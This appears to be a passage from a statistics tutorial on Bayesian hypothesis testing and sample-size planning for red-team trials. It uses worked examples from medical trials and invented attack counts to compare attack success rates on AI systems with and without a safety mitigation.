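The factor almost doubles when nearly all the posterior lies on the predicted side, because H+ no longer puts half its probability on results that didn't happen. It stays the same when the posterior is evenly split. When the data point in the opposite direction, BF+0 shifts sharply towards the null. Jeffreys thought that such a result should also raise doubts about the data or the hypotheses.

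The limit of two applies only to priors that give improvement and worsening equal probability. In the one-arm trial with a known 30% baseline, a flat prior from 0% to 100% gave a factor of 4.0. That prior put only 30% of its probability on improvement, and the posterior probability of improvement was 99.3%. The relation gives 4.0 × 0.993 / 0.30 = 13.3, which is the factor for the flat prior that stopped at 30%.

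An informed prior can have the opposite effect. The alternative centred on a halving, with a standard deviation half the size of that effect, already puts 97.7% of its probability on improvement, so restricting it to improvements raises the factor only from 4.6 to 4.7. The default prior on the log odds ratio is closer to the flat case. It gives a 95% posterior probability of improvement, so BF+0 is 3.7 and BF+- is 20.

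The simple ratio is correct only if the prior under H+ is the prior under H1 with the worsening part removed. It is wrong, for example, if a team uses a default prior for H1 and a half-normal of some other width for H+. *A Generalization of the Savage-Dickey Density Ratio* (Mulder, Wagenmakers and Marsman, 2020) gives a correction for more general cases, but with two attack success rates it is easier to compute P(data | H+) directly.

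### Why the direction is easier to establish

Wagenmakers lost a series of Game of the Goose to his son Theo by 5 games to 2. Bayesian Spectacles' *Redefine Statistical Significance Part VI* uses the score to separate two questions: whether Theo is the better player or the two are equally good, and whether Theo or his father is the better player. The score is weak evidence on the first question, because equally good players often produce it. It is stronger evidence on the second, because the two hypotheses predict opposite results.

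The Game of the Goose is played with dice and involves no decisions, so neither player can be better than the other. Yet with a flat prior on Theo's chance of winning a game, the directional test favours Theo by almost 6 to 1 (BF+- is 5.9), while BF+0 is 1.3.

The same confusion dates back at least to 1881, when Donald MacAlister set a problem in the *Educational Times*. In the problem, 7 of 10 patients treated with Joseph Lister's antiseptic method did well, compared with 9 of 14 treated with ordinary dressings. MacAlister asked for the odds that Lister's success was due to chance. He gave each recovery rate a flat prior, found a 59.8% probability that the rate with Lister's method was higher, and concluded that one could bet nearly 3 to 2 that the difference was not due to chance.

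Jamil, Marsman and colleagues (2017), in *What Are the Odds?*, object that "due to chance" means that the treatments are equally good, and MacAlister's calculation gives that hypothesis zero probability. His 3 to 2 are the odds that Lister's method was better rather than worse. When Jamil and colleagues compared "better" with "equally good", the data favoured "equally good" by 1.8 to 1, or by 2.3 to 1 with a prior that links the two rates. We now know that Lister was right, so the small trial failed to detect a real effect.

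The gap between the two directional factors appears in trials of every size. Kelter reanalysed two medical trials with flat priors. One tested the drug riociguat for a disease that hardens the skin, which got worse in 11 of 59 treated patients and 22 of 60 on a placebo. The other, ICT-107, tested a vaccine for brain cancer, and 49 of 81 vaccinated patients had an immune response, compared with 12 of 43 on a placebo. Kelter reports BF+0 for the first trial and BF+- for the second. The relation supplies the other factors, with "improvement" meaning the better result for the patient:

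| Data | BF10 | BF+0 | BF+- |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacAlister's problem | 0.46 | 0.56 | 1.5 |
| Invented trial, different attacks in each arm | 1.3 | 2.6 | 32 |
| Invented trial, same attacks in both arms | 5.7 | 11 | 92 |
| Riociguat | 2.2 | 4.3 | 67 |
| ICT-107 | 93 | 187 | 3,703 |

The vaccine clearly produced immune responses by either Bayes factor, but one factor is about twenty times the other. The two are also easy to mix up, and Kelter's own summary of the trial labels the 3,703 as BF+0. A report on a mitigation should state both hypotheses in words rather than rely on subscripts.

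The row for paired attacks is the most encouraging for a red team. Running the same 40 attacks on both systems and predicting the direction beforehand brings BF+0 to 11, just past the usual threshold for strong evidence. Either step alone would have left BF+0 short of that threshold.

### The probability that the mitigation helps

To turn these factors into probabilities, we need a prior probability for each of the three hypotheses. Suppose the team gives no effect a probability of one half and each direction a quarter. Multiply each prior by its factor against the null, which is 1 for the null itself:

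Improvement: 0.25 × 2.58 = 0.645

No effect: 0.50 × 1 = 0.500

Worsening: 0.25 × 0.080 = 0.020

These add up to 1.165, and dividing each by the total gives probabilities of 55%, 43% and 2%. The trial has nearly ruled out that the mitigation made things worse, but it has only lowered the probability that it did nothing from 50% to 43%.

The answer depends heavily on the prior for no effect. In this table, the rest of the prior is always split evenly between the two directions:

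| Prior probability of no effect | Improvement | No effect | Worsening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97% | 0% | 3% |
| One third | 71% | 27% | 2% |
| 50% | 55% | 43% | 2% |
| 80% | 24% | 75% | 1% |

Someone who was certain beforehand that the mitigation had some effect can therefore correctly say that there is a 97% probability that it lowers the attack success rate. Many Bayesian analyses report such a probability without stating that condition, because they estimate the two rates with smooth priors and never consider a point null. With half the prior probability on no effect, the paired version of the trial gives an 84% probability of improvement, so better data narrow the disagreement between people who hold these two priors.

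A statistically significant p-value can hide the same remaining doubt. *A tutorial on Bayesian hypothesis testing of correlation coefficients* gives an example of a correlation with a two-sided p-value of 0.011. Its BF10 is 4.4, so someone who started at even odds should still assign a 19% probability to the correlation being exactly zero.

MacAlister's solution also drew an objection about priors. A reader named Elizabeth Blackwood remarked that MacAlister would be less pleased with his answer if Lister had been a superstitious old woman who relied on charms. MacAlister replied that he could write "Mumbo Jumbo" in place of Lister without changing any step of his reasoning. The Bayes factor would indeed stay the same, but Blackwood was right that the conclusion also depends on how plausible the method was beforehand. If a filter that has worked on three earlier models and a filter that nobody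 can explain produce the same counts, they have the same BF+0, but it would be odd to trust them equally.

### What BF+- does when the mitigation is useless

If a mitigation has exactly no effect, neither of the hypotheses that BF+- compares is true, but BF+- can still be far from 1. In a large trial with reasonably smooth priors, the posterior probability of improvement is then equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. BF+- exceeds 10 whenever that probability exceeds 10/11, which happens in 1/11 of trials, or about 9%. In another 9% of trials, BF+- favours worsening by more than 10 to 1.

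Running more attacks does not reduce the chance that a useless mitigation gets a misleading BF+-, because the estimated difference and its standard error shrink at the same rate as the trial grows. In general, a threshold of k lets through a share 1 / (k + 1) of useless mitigations.

Kelter's calculations for small trials come out slightly worse. For the test of improvement against worsening in the ICT-107 example, Kelter searched over all the true rates for which the treatment doesn't help and found the highest probability of passing the threshold anyway. The riociguat example provides a comparison, since Kelter did the same there for BF+0:

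| Threshold | Useless mitigations passing on BF+-, large trials | Kelter's peak for BF+-, ICT-107 designs | Kelter's peak for BF+0, riociguat designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 32.7% | 9% |
| 10 | 9.1% | 12% | 2.1% |
| 30 | 3.2% | 4.1% | not reported |

The last two columns are not a controlled comparison because the designs differ in size, but the gap between them is large. A team that required a BF+- of 3 could approve almost a third of its useless mitigations. Only the threshold of 30 kept Kelter's error rate for BF+- below the conventional 5%.

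BF+0 performs much better because one of its two hypotheses is that the mitigation has no effect. If the true attack success rate is 22.5% in both arms and the priors are flat, BF+0 exceeds 10 in about 0.5% of trials with 40 attacks per arm, 0.2% with 400, and 0.05% with 4,000.

BF+- can favor a positive effect over a negative one even when BF10 favors no effect. Wagenmakers and Ly (2022), in *History and nature of the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox*, constructed three data sets in which BF+- is 48. BF10 is 2 with 20 observations, 1 with 82, and 1/2 with 332. Someone looking at the largest data set should be confident that any effect is positive, but should also think it somewhat more likely than before that there is no effect.

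We can do the same with attack success rates by keeping the difference at about 1.9 standard errors:

| Attacks per arm | Successes without and with | BF+- | BF+0 | Probability of improvement, half the prior on no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 12 and 5 | 32 | 2.6 | 55% |
| 400 | 96 and 74 | 34 | 0.85 | 30% |
| 4,000 | 885 and 815 | 35 | 0.28 | 12% |

In the last row the rates are 22.1% and 20.4%. BF+0 falls partly because the alternative is too wide. But a default prior on the log odds ratio still gives a BF+0 of only about 0.7 for these 8,000 attacks, so a more sensible prior reduces the disagreement but does not remove it.

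### The one-sided p-value in disguise

The two-sided p-value for the invented trial was 0.056. A one-sided test, which counts only results in the predicted direction, halves it to 0.028. The posterior probability of worsening under H1 was 0.030, and it is not a coincidence that this nearly matches the one-sided p-value.

*Reconciling Bayesian and Frequentist Evidence in the One-Sided Testing Problem* (Casella and Berger, 1987) shows that when the null hypothesis covers a whole direction, such as "the mitigation doesn't lower the rate", its lowest possible posterior probability equals the p-value for many classes of priors. For a point null, however, the p-value is much smaller than any posterior probability that a reasonable prior can produce.

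It follows that (1 − p) / p approximates BF+-. For the invented trial it is 0.972 / 0.028, or about 35, compared with the exact value of 32. *The Bayesian lens and Bayesian blinkers* describes the p-value as the probability that the true effect has the opposite sign from the observed one, under a prior so spread out that it hardly favours any value. Priors that are symmetric and peak at zero can only make that probability larger, so the p-value is optimistic. The default prior on the log odds ratio, for instance, raises the probability from 0.028 to 0.047.

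Marsman and Wagenmakers (2017), in *Three insights from a Bayesian interpretation of the one-sided P value*, conclude that p-values work as Bayesian tests of direction and should be used only when the null is known from the outset to be false. On this reading, a one-sided p-value of 0.05 corresponds to a Bayes factor of 19 for a positive over a negative effect (BF+-). Because this Bayes factor compares only the two directions, 19 to 1 should not be read as the odds against a useless mitigation. A useless mitigation passes this threshold in 1/20 of large trials, which is the 5% error rate of the classical test.

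Classical statistics encourages the mistake by using the same one-sided test for two different nulls, "the rate is unchanged" and "the rate is unchanged or higher". It can do this because a test that rarely rejects when the rate is unchanged will reject even more rarely when the rate is higher. Bayesian Spectacles' *Curiouser and Curiouser* argues that the two nulls nevertheless predict different data and should receive different support. Learning that a mitigation could only help is a reason to restrict the alternative from H1 to H+, but not to change the sceptic's null that the mitigation does nothing.

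BF+- is appropriate when a developer must ship one of two system prompts that are otherwise equally good. It then hardly matters whether the two are exactly equally safe, only which is more likely to be safer. BF+- is not enough when a mitigation slows the product down or blocks legitimate requests, because deploying one that doesn't improve safety would make the product worse for no benefit.

### When a team may rule out worsening

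BF+0 compares improvement with no effect, so reporting it alone leaves out the possibility that the mitigation made things worse. Kelter considers this reasonable in a trial where both groups get the standard treatment and one also gets an extra drug known not to interfere with it. The nearest equivalent for an AI system is a filter that reads the finished response and either passes it on or blocks it. The filter can't turn a harmless response into a harmful one, so for any given response it can't raise the chance of a successful attack.

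Even here, the assumption holds in fewer cases than it seems to. An attacker who adapts can learn from a block message which words set off the filter. Developers may also relax the model's own refusals because they trust the filter to catch what gets through. Pairing the attacks provides a partial check. In the paired version of the invented trial, one attack succeeded only against the protected system. If the filter does nothing but block, this can happen only when the model, by chance, answers differently the second time. A team can test for that by rerunning the attack or by passing the stored responses from the unprotected system through the filter.

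Safety training and system prompts provide no such guarantee, because they change what the model writes. A system prompt that describes forbidden requests in detail could give an attacker ideas, and training against one kind of attack could weaken the model's resistance to another. Worsening should stay on the list for these mitigations, even if the team thinks it's unlikely.

A team that rules out worsening in advance can miss evidence that a mitigation made the system easier to attack. Suppose 5 of 40 attacks succeed against the unprotected system and 12 of 40 succeed against the protected one. BF+0 is 0.08, which favors no effect over improvement by 12.5 to 1. If the team split its prior evenly between no effect and improvement, it would conclude with 93% probability that the mitigation does nothing. With a quarter of the prior on worsening, the same data give a 55% probability that the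 mitigation made the system *easier* to attack. The first team would dismiss the mitigation as useless and might leave it switched on because it seems to do no harm.

Excluding worsening also inflates the probability of improvement when the results look good. With 12 and 5 successes, that probability is 55% when worsening has a quarter of the prior, and 72% when that quarter goes to improvement, which splits the prior evenly between improvement and no effect. The Bayes factor is 2.58 in both calculations, so the increase comes only from the prior.

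A team can avoid most of this by reporting both BF+0 and BF-0. This also removes the temptation to choose a direction after seeing the results, which would nearly double the Bayes factor without any more evidence. The team still has to say before the trial which factor its claim depends on.

### Better, and better by enough

H+ is true if the mitigation lowers the attack success rate from 30% to 29.9%. Few developers would slow down a product for that, so evidence for H+ does not settle whether the mitigation is worth having. The posterior distributions of the two rates can give probabilities for larger reductions:

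| Reduction in the attack success rate | Probability if no effect is ruled out | Probability with half the prior on no effect |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 97% | 55% |
| More than 5 points | 91% | 52% |
| More than 10 points | 77% | 44% |
| More than 15 points | 57% | 33% |
| More than 20 points | 35% | 20% |

If the developer needs a reduction of at least 10 points to justify the cost, the probability that the mitigation achieves this is 44% or 77%, depending on how much weight one gives to the possibility of no effect. Both are well below the 97% suggested by the direction of the effect alone.

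These figures also depend on the flat priors more than they appear to. The Morey–Wagenmakers relation works for any range of effects, so we can use it to compare large improvements with small ones. If the mitigation helps at all, the two flat priors imply an 81% chance, before the trial, that it helps by more than 10 points. After the trial, that chance is 80%. The Bayes factor for an improvement of more than 10 points against a smaller one is about 0.9, so the eighty attacks provide almost no evidence about whether the improvement is large or small. A developer who expected most working mitigations to bring small gains should still expect a small gain from this one, even though the observed rate fell by 17.5 points.

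## How many trials to compare two attack success rates

Suppose a mitigation truly halves the attack success rate, from 30% to 15%, and a red team tests it with 40 attacks in each arm, as in the invented trial. With flat priors, BF+0 reaches 3 in only 35% of such trials and 10 in 18%. Most teams would therefore use all 80 attacks and still be unable to say whether the mitigation works.

Before the first attack, a team can calculate how likely a given number of attacks is to produce a clear result, or how many attacks it needs for a chosen probability of one. The methods below suit attacks that succeed at least about 5% of the time, because rarer successes call for different methods. They also assume that attacks are independent, so a team whose attacks come in families should multiply the required number by the design effect.

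### Three probabilities to plan for

A plan needs a threshold k, the Bayes factor that the decision-maker would find compelling. Kelter defines three probabilities in terms of it. Written for BF10, they are

power = P(BF10 ≥ k | H1)

misleading evidence = P(BF10 ≥ k | H0)

support for no effect = P(BF01 ≥ k | H0).

Bayesian power is the chance that a working mitigation reaches the threshold for compelling evidence in its favour. The probability of misleading evidence is the chance that a useless mitigation reaches the same threshold. A team that wants to drop useless mitigations with confidence can set a separate threshold for evidence of no effect.

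The calculation is easiest when the red team attacks only the protected system and everyone accepts a baseline of 30%. For this design, Kelter and Pawel find the counts at which the Bayes factor crosses the threshold, then add up the probabilities of those counts. Take 40 attacks, an H1 of exactly 15% and a threshold of 10. Six or fewer successes give a factor of at least 10 for the halving, and twelve or more give at least 10 for no effect. The binomial formula then gives these probabilities:

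| Result of 40 attacks | If the mitigation halves the rate | If it does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Factor of 10 or more for the halving | 61% | 2.4% |
| Neither | 38% | 42% |
| Factor of 10 or more for no effect | 1.2% | 56% |

As is typical, strongly misleading results are rare with this design, but about four trials in ten end without a clear answer. With a known baseline, the chance that a useless mitigation produces a Bayes factor of k or more is at most 1/k, because BF10 averages 1 when H0 is true. Power therefore usually determines the sample size.

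Many planners estimate these probabilities by simulating thousands of trials. Kelter and Pawel object that tutorials often recommend a fixed number of simulations, such as 10,000, without checking whether it is enough. If the true power is 80%, the estimate has a standard error of 1.3 percentage points with 1,000 simulated trials and 0.4 points with 10,000. That precision is usually enough for a red team, but for yes-or-no outcomes the exact sum is just as easy to compute and has no simulation error.

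### Planning with one prior and analysing with another

The table considers only two possibilities, a halving of the attack success rate and no effect. A real team is less sure, and has to express its uncertainty in two priors. The design prior describes what the team expects the true rates to be, and the team uses it to predict which counts the trial will produce. The team uses the analysis prior to calculate the Bayes factor once the counts are in.

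The design and analysis priors can differ because they serve different people. Kelter expects drug regulators to insist on an uninformative analysis prior and to be suspicious of an informative one, since a company might choose it to get by with fewer patients. An informative design prior worries them less. Similarly, a team testing a mitigation could base the design prior on its own hopes for a filter, while the people who approve the release choose the analysis prior. If the team is too optimistic, its trial will be too small and will probably be inconclusive, but its optimism will not bias the Bayes factor.

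A design prior can be a single pair of rates. The 18% at the start comes from flat analysis priors and a design prior of exactly 30% and 15%. Power computed for exact rates is the same as power in classical statistics, except that the trial has to pass a Bayes factor threshold instead of a p-value threshold.

### A calculation by hand

For a rough sample size, all one needs is the average amount of evidence in one attack. Go back to the known baseline of 30% and an H1 of 15%. Each successful attack changes the natural logarithm of the Bayes factor by ln(0.15 / 0.30) = −0.693, and each failed attack changes it by ln(0.85 / 0.70) = 0.194. If the halving is real, 15% of attacks succeed, so the average change per attack is

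0.15 × (−0.693) + 0.85 × 0.194 = 0.061.

A factor of 10 has a logarithm of 2.303, and 2.303 / 0.061 is about 38 attacks. The general rule is

trials ≈ ln k / [p2 × ln(p2 / p1) + (1 − p2) × ln((1 − p2) / (1 − p1))].

A drop from 3% to 1.5% also halves the success rate, but each attack changes the log Bayes factor by only 0.0047 on average, so the comparison takes about 490 attacks. Nearly every attack fails under both hypotheses, so a failure is very weak evidence for either one.

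These figures are the numbers of attacks at which the *average* log factor reaches the threshold, and about half of all trials will be below average. With 38 attacks, the exact power to detect a fall from 30% to 15% is 49%. Power first reaches 80% at 67 attacks, but it drops to 74% at 71 and stays above 80% only from 81 attacks onward. The dips occur because successes come in whole numbers. From 67 to 71 attacks, the trial passes with at most 12 successes, so each extra attack lowers the power by adding another chance of a thirteenth. To allow for these dips, Kelter's software accepts a sample size only if the next ten sizes also meet the target.

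The comparison takes many more attacks when the baseline is uncertain. Suppose the sceptic's hypothesis is that both systems have a rate of 22.5%, and the halving hypothesis is that the rate is 30% for the unprotected system and 15% for the protected one. One attack on each system then changes the log factor by 0.033 on average, so reaching a Bayes factor of 10 takes about 70 attacks on each system, or 140 in total, compared with 38 when the baseline is known. The baseline estimate is about as noisy as the estimate of the protected rate, which roughly doubles the number of attacks needed on the protected system, and the team has to attack the unprotected system just as often. Old test results can replace new attacks on the unprotected system only if they come from the same system, the same kind of attacks and the same judge.

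### Kelter's exact method for two arms

With two arms there is no single critical count, because whether 5 successes on the protected system are compelling depends on how many there were on the other one. Kelter's method, published in March 2026, has eight steps:

1. Choose the design prior.
2. Choose the analysis prior.
3. Work out the probability of every possible pair of counts under each hypothesis.
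4. Write down the Bayes factor for a pair of counts.
5. Compare that factor with the threshold for every pair.
6. Keep the pairs that pass.
7. Add up the probabilities of those pairs, using the design prior, to get the power and the probability of misleading evidence.
8. Repeat with larger samples until the trial meets its targets.

Kelter illustrates this with 5 patients per arm, flat priors and a threshold of 3. Each arm can have 0 to 5 successes, so there are 36 pairs of counts. BF10 exceeds 3 for 12 of them: 0 and 3, 0 and 4, 0 and 5, 1 and 4, 1 and 5, 2 and 5, and the same pairs reversed. Under flat design priors each pair has probability 1/36, so the power is 12/36, or 33%. In a red-team comparison, half of the 12 would suggest that the mitigation made the system easier to attack. This is one reason to plan for BF+0 if the claim is about improvement.

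We can get the other two probabilities from the same grid. If the arms share one rate with a flat prior, the twelve pairs have a total probability of 5.8%, which is the chance of misleading evidence. A trial of this size can support "no effect" by more than 3 to 1 only if every attack in both arms fails or every attack succeeds, which has a total probability of 18% under the same assumption.

With 40 attacks per arm, the grid has 1,681 pairs of success counts, which a computer can check quickly. If a pair passes when BF+0 reaches 10, then 12 successes on the unprotected system pass with at most 3 on the protected one, and 16 pass with at most 6. If the true rates are 30% and 15%, the probabilities of all the passing pairs add up to the 18% quoted at the start.

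### What the riociguat trial would have needed

Kelter applies the method to the riociguat trial, where BF+0 was 4.3 with 119 patients. Success means a patient's skin disease did not get worse, so a good drug raises the success rate. All the analysis priors are flat.

| Target | Threshold | Design prior | Patients in both arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% power | 3 | Flat | 309 |
| 80% power | 3 | Exactly 40% and 60% | 204 |
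| 80% power | 10 | Beta(1, 2) and Beta(2, 1) | 136 |
| 80% chance of support for no effect | 3 | Flat | 168 |

The paper's sample sizes are totals across both arms, though its wording is inconsistent. It describes the 204 as 102 per arm and the 136 as 68 per arm, but it also says that 309 patients would have been needed "in both arms", and a comment in its example code describes the output as a number per group. The software manual, Kelter's (2026) *Bayes Factor Design for Two-Arm Binomial Trials*, defines the search range as the total sample size. A normal approximation also supports reading the figures as totals, since it gives about 155 and 103 patients per arm for the first two rows. A red team that read 309 as the number per arm would run twice as many attacks as it needed.

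With flat design priors, the actual trial had a power of 71% and a 1.7% chance of misleading evidence. Kelter concludes that the moderate evidence for the drug is "not backed by solid long-term error guarantees". That describes the design fairly but does not weaken the result, because the data are 4.3 times as probable under improvement as under no effect, whatever the power was. Power is useful for planning the next trial, since it helps estimate how often a trial like this one ends without an answer.

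The requirement falls from 309 patients to 136, even though the threshold rises from 3 to 10, because the design priors also change. By a normal approximation, raising the threshold to 10 with flat design priors would increase the requirement from 309 to roughly 500. The new design priors then reduce it to 136. Kelter calls them slightly informative, but once the analysis restricts them to improvements, the average increase in the drug's success rate under these priors is 44 percentage points, compared with 18 in the actual trial.

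For the fixed rates of 40% and 60%, Kelter reports that even 200 patients are not enough at a threshold of 10, and the approximation suggests about 300. As the earlier comparison of thresholds showed, the stricter threshold protects better against useless drugs.

Flat design priors have a different problem. The average improvement under them is 33 points, which is already generous, yet they also put 19% of their probability on improvements of less than 10 points. A trial can hardly detect those, so raising power from 70% to 80% takes a great many patients. Neither prior is a good model of what a red team expects from a filter. A team that thinks the filter will roughly halve the attack success rate should use a design prior that reflects this, even if it keeps flat priors for the analysis.

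### A formula, and a table of trials per arm

Pawel and Held (2024), in *Closed-Form Power and Sample Size Calculations for Bayes Factors*, show that some sample sizes don't need a computer search. Their simplest formula applies when H1 names one exact effect and the design prior assumes that same effect. In the notation used here it is

n = σ² × [z + √(z² + 2 ln k)]² / Δ².

Δ is the size of the effect, σ² is the variance that one observation contributes, and z is the normal quantile for the desired power, 0.84 for 80%. For two rates, Pawel and Held list the arcsine scale, on which

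Δ = arcsin √p1 − arcsin √p2,

σ² is 1/2, and n is the number of attacks per arm. This scale is convenient because sampling error is about the same size at every rate.

For a fall from 30% to 15%, Δ is 0.580 − 0.398 = 0.182. At a threshold of 10, the square bracket is 0.84 + √(0.71 + 4.61) = 3.15, and its square is 9.90. Therefore n = 0.5 × 9.90 / 0.0331, or about 150 attacks per arm. Every entry in this table comes from the same formula, with 80% power and fractions rounded up:

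| True fall in the attack success rate | Threshold 3 | Threshold 10 | Threshold 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 25% | 48 | 73 | 94 |
| 30% to 15% | 98 | 150 | 194 |
| 20% to 10% | 161 | 246 | 319 |
| 10% to 5% | 350 | 535 | 693 |
| 30% to 5% | 26 | 40 | 52 |

The approximation is accurate in the middle of the table. Calculating directly from the binomial likelihoods, with rates of 30% and 15% against a shared rate of 22.5%, also gives 80% power at 150 attacks per arm. The approximation is least reliable in the last row, where the formula predicts only about two successful attacks on the protected system.

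The first four rows are all halvings, but the required number of trials rises more than sevenfold from the first to the fourth. Knowing only that a mitigation "halves attacks" is therefore not enough to tell how many trials were needed to demonstrate it. The last row shows that 40 attacks per arm are enough to detect a mitigation that stops five out of six attacks that would otherwise succeed. If the mitigation instead halves a 30% success rate, the formula gives 40 attacks per arm a power of only 27% at a threshold of 10, and 55% at a threshold of 3.

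Raising the Bayes factor threshold from 3 to 10 increases the required sample by only about half, and raising it from 10 to 30 adds another 30%. Raising the power has a similar effect. In Pawel and Held's example, where the means of two groups differ by one standard deviation, a threshold of 10 requires 20 people per group for 80% power, 29 for 90% and 38 for 95%. The effect size matters most, because halving Δ quadruples the sample.

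Human red teams will struggle to run this many attacks. At the pace of the participatory red-teaming study, 150 attacks per arm would take about 55 hours. Running the same attacks on both systems reduces the number needed. If the outcomes overlap as much as in the paired version of the invented trial, pairing lowers the variance of the difference by about 40%, so roughly 90 paired attacks on each system would give a comparison as precise as 150 unpaired ones.

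### When the planners are unsure of the effect

The table is a best case because it assumes that H1 specifies the true effect exactly. Pawel and Held show how relaxing this assumption increases the sample size, using a trial of the antidepressant mirtazapine for agitation in people with dementia. The investigators expected the drug to lower agitation by 6 points on a standard scale, and a classical calculation with 80% power gave 99 patients per group. A Bayes factor design with a threshold of 10 needs 124 per group, or 195 if the planners allow for uncertainty about the true effect, with a standard deviation of 2 points around the expected 6. When the trial was run, patients on the drug scored only 1.74 points lower, and the Bayes factor favoured no effect over a 6-point reduction by just 2.7 to 1.

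Uncertainty about the effect size also raises the number of attacks needed. Suppose the analysis prior is a normal distribution centred on a halving, with a standard deviation half the size of the effect. If the true success rate falls from 30% to 15%, a normal approximation on the log odds scale gives about 175 attacks per arm for a Bayes factor threshold of 10. If the planners also use that distribution as the design prior, the requirement roughly doubles, to about 350, because the trial now has to detect many effects smaller than a halving.

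Running more attacks can't always make up for a wrong guess about the effect size. Pawel and Held show that power has a ceiling when H1 is a single exact effect but the design prior is spread out. If the true effect is less than half the predicted one, it is closer to zero than to the prediction, so a larger sample only strengthens the evidence for no effect. The ceiling is 84% when H1 is an exact halving and the design prior is the one just described. An analysis prior that covers a range of effects has no such ceiling, which is a good reason to prefer one even though it needs somewhat more attacks.

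At the other extreme, planners can use a default prior centred on no effect for both the design and the analysis. With the default prior on the log odds ratio, Pawel and Held's formula for this case gives about 1,700 attacks per arm for 80% power at rates near 22.5%, and almost five times as many for 90% power. Pawel and Held call the assumption unrealistic, since people who design a study usually have reasons to expect an effect.

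A team can run into this by accident, because the BFpower.props function in Wong and colleagues' BayesPower package, which plans comparisons of two rates, uses the analysis prior as the design prior by default. The user should instead enter two exact rates or two beta distributions. The function has no directional option, so a team that plans to report BF+0 will do better with Kelter's bfbin2arm. In that package, H+ means more successes in the second arm, so the team should either request BF-0 or count failed attacks as successes.

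Kelter's package can also plan for arms of different sizes, which is useful if trials on one system cost less. Unequal arms usually raise the total sample size. For the ICT-107 vaccine trial, one design needs 72 patients when the arms are equal and 83 when twice as many people get the vaccine as the placebo.

### Why support for no effect takes longer

If H1 names one exact effect, evidence accumulates equally fast in both directions. The 124 patients per group that give the mirtazapine design 80% power also give it an 80% chance of a factor of 10 for no effect if the drug does nothing. This symmetry disappears when H1 covers a range of effects. Here are the attacks per arm that give an 80% chance of a factor of 10, from a normal approximation to the log odds ratio:

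| Analysis prior on the log odds ratio | For an effect, if the rate falls from 30% to 15% | For no effect, if both rates are 22.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly a halving | 160 | 145 |
| Centred on a halving, standard deviation 0.445 | 175 | 750 |
| Centred on zero, standard deviation 1 (default) | 215 | 5,900 |

(The 160 differs slightly from the 150 in the earlier table because the two calculations use different scales.)

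Evidence for no effect builds more slowly than evidence for a large effect because H1 also allows small effects, which predict almost the same counts as H0. If the mitigation really halves the success rate, each new attack multiplies the Bayes factor against H0 by a roughly constant amount on average, so the factor grows exponentially. If the mitigation does nothing, the data soon rule out the large effects but not the small ones, and H1 is penalized only for the probability it spread over the large effects. With the default prior, that penalty grows with the square root of the sample size, so doubling the Bayes factor for no effect takes four times as many attacks. Even if both arms had exactly the same success rate, the default analysis would need more than 1,100 attacks per arm to reach a Bayes factor of 10 in favor of H0.

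The riociguat figures seem to contradict this, with only 168 patients needed to support no effect and 309 needed for power, because the threshold for no effect was only 3 and the flat analysis priors are so wide that they favour the null early on. Kelter left that threshold at 3 when raising the other one to 10. If both were 10, then under the square-root rule support for no effect would need nearly 1,900 patients, about eleven times as many, while power under flat priors would need only about 500.

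The invented trial was unlikely to produce strong evidence that the mitigation has no effect. With flat priors, 40 attacks per arm and a true attack success rate of 22.5% in both arms, the data favour no effect over improvement by at least 3 to 1 in about two-thirds of trials. They favour it by at least 10 to 1 in fewer than one trial in ten, and only when the protected system happens to do clearly worse than the unprotected one.

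A team that wants to be able to drop a useless mitigation can accept a lower Bayes factor threshold for that decision. With the default prior, a threshold of 3 requires about 520 attacks per arm instead of 5,900. The team can also test a more specific claim. Suppose a vendor promises a 90% reduction from a baseline attack success rate of 30%, but the product does nothing. With about 30 attacks per arm, the team has an 80% chance of getting a Bayes factor of at least 10 in favor of no effect over the vendor's claim.

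## How many trials when attacks rarely succeed

Suppose that 1% of attacks beat the unprotected system and that a mitigation halves this rate. If a red team makes 40 attacks on the protected system, there is an 82% chance that they all fail. Without the mitigation, that chance would be 67%, so the most likely result has a Bayes factor of 0.82 / 0.67, or about 1.2. When attacks succeed this rarely, a few dozen trials will usually produce no successful attacks, and that result is almost no evidence about whether the mitigation works.

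### What a clean result is worth

Take the easiest case first, in which everyone accepts the baseline p1 and the red team attacks only the protected system. H0 says that the rate is unchanged, and H1 says that it has halved. At a rate of p, n independent attacks all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The Bayes factor of a clean result is therefore

BF10 = [(1 − p1/2) / (1 − p1)]^n.

At a 1% baseline, each failed attack multiplies the factor by 0.995 / 0.99, or about 1.005. The number of clean trials needed for a factor of k is

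n = ln k / ln[(1 − p1/2) / (1 − p1)],

which is close to 2 × ln k / p1 when p1 is small. If the baseline is ten times lower, the team needs ten times as many clean trials.

Kaur calculated these numbers in July 2026 with the hypothesis labels reversed. Kaur's H1 is an elevated-risk rate, which corresponds to the unchanged rate here, so Kaur's threshold of 0.1 is a BF10 of 10 here.

| BF10 for a halving | 1% baseline | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
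|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

To get the required factor, Kaur divides the harm from deploying an unsafe system by the harm from an unnecessary delay, then multiplies by the prior odds that the system is unsafe. A regulator who starts at even odds and considers unsafe deployment a hundred times worse than unnecessary delay needs a factor of 100, so the bottom row applies.

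Clean trials, in which the attack fails, support H1 more strongly when it predicts a larger reduction in the attack success rate. At a 1% baseline, a Bayes factor of 10 takes 2,281 clean trials if H1 is a 10% reduction, 458 if it is a halving and 230 if it is complete elimination. An H1 that spreads its probability evenly from 0% to 1% needs 360. No alternative predicts a clean result better than elimination does, so 40 clean trials at this baseline can't give a factor above 1.5, whatever the prior.

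### The feasibility boundary

A team can also fix the number of trials, n, and calculate the lowest baseline at which a clean result reaches a factor of k. For a halving, this is roughly 2 × ln k / n. Kaur assumes that nobody can run more than 100,000 independent prompts, so the lowest baseline for a factor of 10 is about 1 in 22,000. If harm is rarer than that, no feasible fixed set of prompts can reach a factor of 10, even if every attack fails.

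A successful attack is twice as probable at the old rate as at half of it, so it counts 2 to 1 against a halving. A clean result is the stronger evidence only if its own factor exceeds 2. That gives a second boundary for each sample size:

| Clean trials | Lowest baseline for a factor of 10 | Baseline below which one success outweighs a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10.6% | 3.4% |
| 520 | 0.88% | 0.27% |
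| 2,100 | 0.22% | 0.066% |
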